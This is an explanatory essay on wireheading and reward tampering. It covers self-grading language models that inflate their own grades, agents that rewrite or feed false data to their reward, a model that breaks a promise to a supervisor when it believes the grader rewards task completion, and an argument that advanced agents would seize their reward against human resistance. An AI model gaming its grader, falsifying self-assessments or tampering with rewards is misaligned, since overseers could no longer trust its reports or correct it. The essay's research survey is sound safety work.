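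Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the program that computes its reward, or it can feed that program false information. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to rewrite its score. A self-driving car might instead exploit a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination.

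The two kinds need different remedies. In the researchers' running example, an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. A plan to rewrite the reward function so that rocks also earn 1, and then deliver three rocks, would score 3 under the new function but −3 under the current one. An agent built to judge plans by its current function would rather deliver a single diamond, which scores 1.

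That design does not stop the agent from taping pictures of diamonds to its camera, because the current function counts them as real. Designers could prevent this by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has just taped up a picture should know there is no diamond behind it.

An agent that sees through the same camera as its reward function has some incentive not to tamper with the camera, because it needs the information. A model that grades its own work has no such incentive, because giving a bad summary a perfect grade does not make its next task any harder.

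### Why the top grade wins

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove when wireheading is the best policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action is always available and always produces a measured reward of 1. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The discount per step is γ. The proof has three steps:

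1. An agent that always wireheads collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can collect more, because no single reward exceeds 1.
2. An agent that starts with one honest action earns at most r for it. Even if it then does as well as possible, its later rewards add at most γ/(1 − γ).
3. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves at least 1 − r, which is greater than 0.

With a discount of 0.9 and an honest reward of 0.6, wireheading is worth 1/0.1 = 10. One honest action followed by the best possible future is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. An agent that always works honestly collects 6. The optimal policy therefore wireheads in every situation, and planning further ahead does not change this.

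When a model grades itself, each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1. The top grade meets the assumptions because the model can give it after any answer and always receives a reward of 1, regardless of the answer's quality.

The proof also shows that if an outside check deducted 0.5 for each false grade, wireheading would earn 0.5 per step, less than the 0.6 from honest work. But the lemma only describes the best policy and doesn't establish whether a given learning algorithm will find it.

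### Self-grades as rewards

Africa and Ting tested this with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Each run used a simple policy gradient for 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

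| Condition | Does the model write a grade? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's grade |

The *direct* reward that Llama gave itself on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its outside score stayed near 0.05. The outside score reached about 0.20 when it was used as the reward instead. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Under self-grading, it was about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work is less likely to earn a high score on them, while a top self-grade guarantees the reward.

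In the honest condition, the model follows the same instructions and writes a grade, but the grade does not affect the reward. This isolates the effect of linking the two. Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 came from that link.

Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from the scoring method, which gives a good summary a low score if its wording differs from the reference. If a model's summaries scored 0.20 and the model gave them a seemingly reasonable grade of 0.75, the measured inflation would be 0.55. On film reviews and arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

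Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right under self-grading, even as it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat task success and high grades as two sources of reward. A simpler possibility is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums, which are easy, and kept that skill without being rewarded for using it. Once nearly every grade is at the top, the reward hardly differs from its running average, so the policy gradient makes almost no further changes to the model.

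The experiment tested only two small models and one very simple form of wireheading, so it doesn't show how larger models would behave. Ignoring the model's own grade in training removed the incentive to inflate it, but then someone has to supply the outside score that self-grading was supposed to replace. Africa and Ting add that a model aware of its situation might inflate even a grade ignored in training if people used that grade to decide whether to deploy the model.

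### Satisfaction on demand

The lemma covers cases in which wireheading earns the most reward. Metoyer's agents, which could reset their own "needs", failed in a case where wireheading did not.

Metoyer's calculation caps the satisfaction reward. Each of the agent's three needs starts at 0.5, and its total drive is the sum of their squares, 0.75. The reward is the fall in total drive. Picking up the key sets one need to zero and earns 0.25, while the reset earns 0.75 at once. When the needs grow back, the agent loses reward by the same rule, so it cannot accumulate more reward by resetting them repeatedly.

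After discounting, routes to the goal that included one or two resets earned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked, while the trained agents earned about 0.7.

The agents did not overuse the reset either. Their choices among seven actions stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they chose the reset on only 6 to 10 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for random play. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once during training, but very few learned to do it reliably. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that random behaviour already includes enough resets to keep the needs low. The agent would then collect nearly all the available satisfaction without learning anything, and these frequent rewards would obscure the rare one for reaching the goal.

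In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents succeeded when they trained on the goal alone. All 20 succeeded when they also had the satisfaction reward, but only 1 did when the reset was available as well. The satisfaction reward therefore helped only when agents could not produce it at will. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for the reset led to only two more successes, which suggests that a penalty has to be large enough to influence what the agent learns.

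### When self-judging helps

Self-grading has also improved models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had written the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. The reward is *fitted* because it depends on these human rankings, although the researchers added no new ones later.

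In each round, the model wrote four answers to a new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without training a separate reward model. The improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

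| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first stage = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-derived examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| One self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became better at both answering and grading. Most of the improvement in grading came from training on examples that matched human rankings, which raised its agreement with humans from 65.1 to 78.7 percent before any self-grading. The two self-graded rounds added another three points.

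The win rates are harder to interpret because the answers grew longer. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to receive higher ratings. A blind comparison on 50 prompts also favoured the later versions, though the researchers did the judging themselves. The model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers think the training mostly helped the model use what it already knew, and that the original prompts contained too few reasoning tasks.

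These models had little opportunity to benefit from grade inflation. Suppose four answers receive average grades of 2.7, 3, 4 and 4.3. The last and first become a training pair, with the last marked as the better answer. If the model raised all four grades by half a point, the pair would be the same. If it gave every answer a 5, the researchers would discard the tie and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The training pairs also contain only the answers, so, unlike in Africa and Ting's experiment, training never directly reinforces writing a high grade.

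A model trained this way can still learn to write answers that it overrates. Its judgments also depend heavily on how it is asked to grade. Before the model had any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time when it added up points for separate criteria, but only 26.6 percent when it chose from a list of quality levels. Yuan and colleagues ran only three stages, expected the gains to level off, and left open whether reward hacking would appear.

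Later work has tried to make the grades more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning to address the weakness in mathematics. It also describes an earlier variant in which the model evaluates its own judgments. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model's different internal ways of scoring an answer to agree.

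*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability of the model's own answer, not a written grade. Each round's training target doubles the difference in log-probability between two answers. If one answer is twice as likely as another, the first round's target makes it four times as likely, and the second makes it sixteen times as likely. This is the sharpening that confidence rewards produce ("Confidence and majority vote as the reward"), so the guarantees do not show that a model's explicit grades will stay accurate.

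### Whether an advanced agent would seize its reward

When a language model grades its own work, its training setup allows it to give itself a high grade. But some researchers expect far more capable agents to take control of rewards that people have tried to keep out of their reach. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base this prediction on an ambiguity that no evidence can remove.

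Cohen illustrates it with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to work out whether it should increase the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera, since both explanations fit everything it has seen.

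The agent could test these explanations by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. It would receive a reward of 1 even though the world is no better, which supports the second explanation, that reward depends on what the camera sees. An agent that plans to maximise its reward would then have reason to control what the camera sees. The box already measures the world perfectly, so more accurate measurement would not help.

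Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Besides the ambiguity about the box, this outcome requires an agent that is powerful enough to overcome people who try to stop it and that gains more by fighting them than by cooperating.

### Turner's reply

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) questions whether training produces agents that plan for reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one, so an agent can earn a great deal of reward without being a reward optimizer.

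Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because it has never received a reward for thinking about the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to care about button-pressing instead of picking up litter. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves that function alone for much the same reason.

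One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the robot could just as easily learn to approach red things. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most human desires are for other things.

Another objection is that theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Those guarantees hold only if the agent explores its options thoroughly, including the harmful ones. Like Byrnes, Turner points to people who never try an addictive drug.

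Turner limits the argument to algorithms such as PPO that adjust a policy directly from rewards. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for many other algorithms. This narrows the disagreement, because the lemma and the box both concern which plan would earn the most reward, while Turner disputes that PPO and similar methods produce agents that look for such plans.

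### What the experiments say about motives

Africa and Ting's models behaved as the lemma predicts, but Turner's account explains their behavior just as well. Some grades were higher than others by chance, and the policy gradient reinforced the higher ones, just as it reinforced the thermostat's use of the lamp. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it understands what pressing it would do, but a model that grades its own work can press it from the first round.

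In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models on a sequence of tasks that made increasingly serious kinds of cheating possible. Models that had learned flattery went on to falsify a checklist, and some then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been able to do in training. They rewrote it in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. The result shows that a model can extend what it has learned to tampering with its reward, though even training designed to encourage cheating seldom led to such tampering.

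*Greed Is Learned* (Che, 2026) reports that models learned to follow a visible display of their payoff when doing so was rewarded, and returned to safe behaviour once the display was hidden. The result fits Turner's claim that training strengthens what has worked before. It also shows that the reward itself can become one of the things a model learns to pursue.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

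*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the question directly. A model that aims for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and developers agree. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made the two disagree.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both sets mentioned honesty and finishing tasks equally often, so a difference in the copies' behaviour should reflect whether they follow the grader's preferences or the leadership's. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because models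 often recognise such a prompt as a test.

In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The researchers tested versions saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
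|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would earn a high score. In similar tests of coding style, the model also shifted towards the grader's preferences, while its preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed much less. Ordinary capability training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

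This counts against a strong reading of Turner, in which rewards shape a model's habits but are not among its reasons for acting. The mechanism Turner describes could still produce it. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so its reasoning can include them, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay had not analysed how this earlier training affects its argument.

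The promise test doesn't show that a model is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because a model that broke its promise also finished the task. A transcript in the researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. None of these tests gave the model a chance to seize its grader, the behaviour Cohen and colleagues predict.

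Højmark and colleagues also could not tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model, not yet trained for alignment, whose reasoning could be interpreted in almost any way because it speculated at such length about what its testers wanted it to think. The difference would matter once nobody was grading the model, because a model that had sought approval only to protect some other goal would no longer have a reason to behave as its graders wanted.
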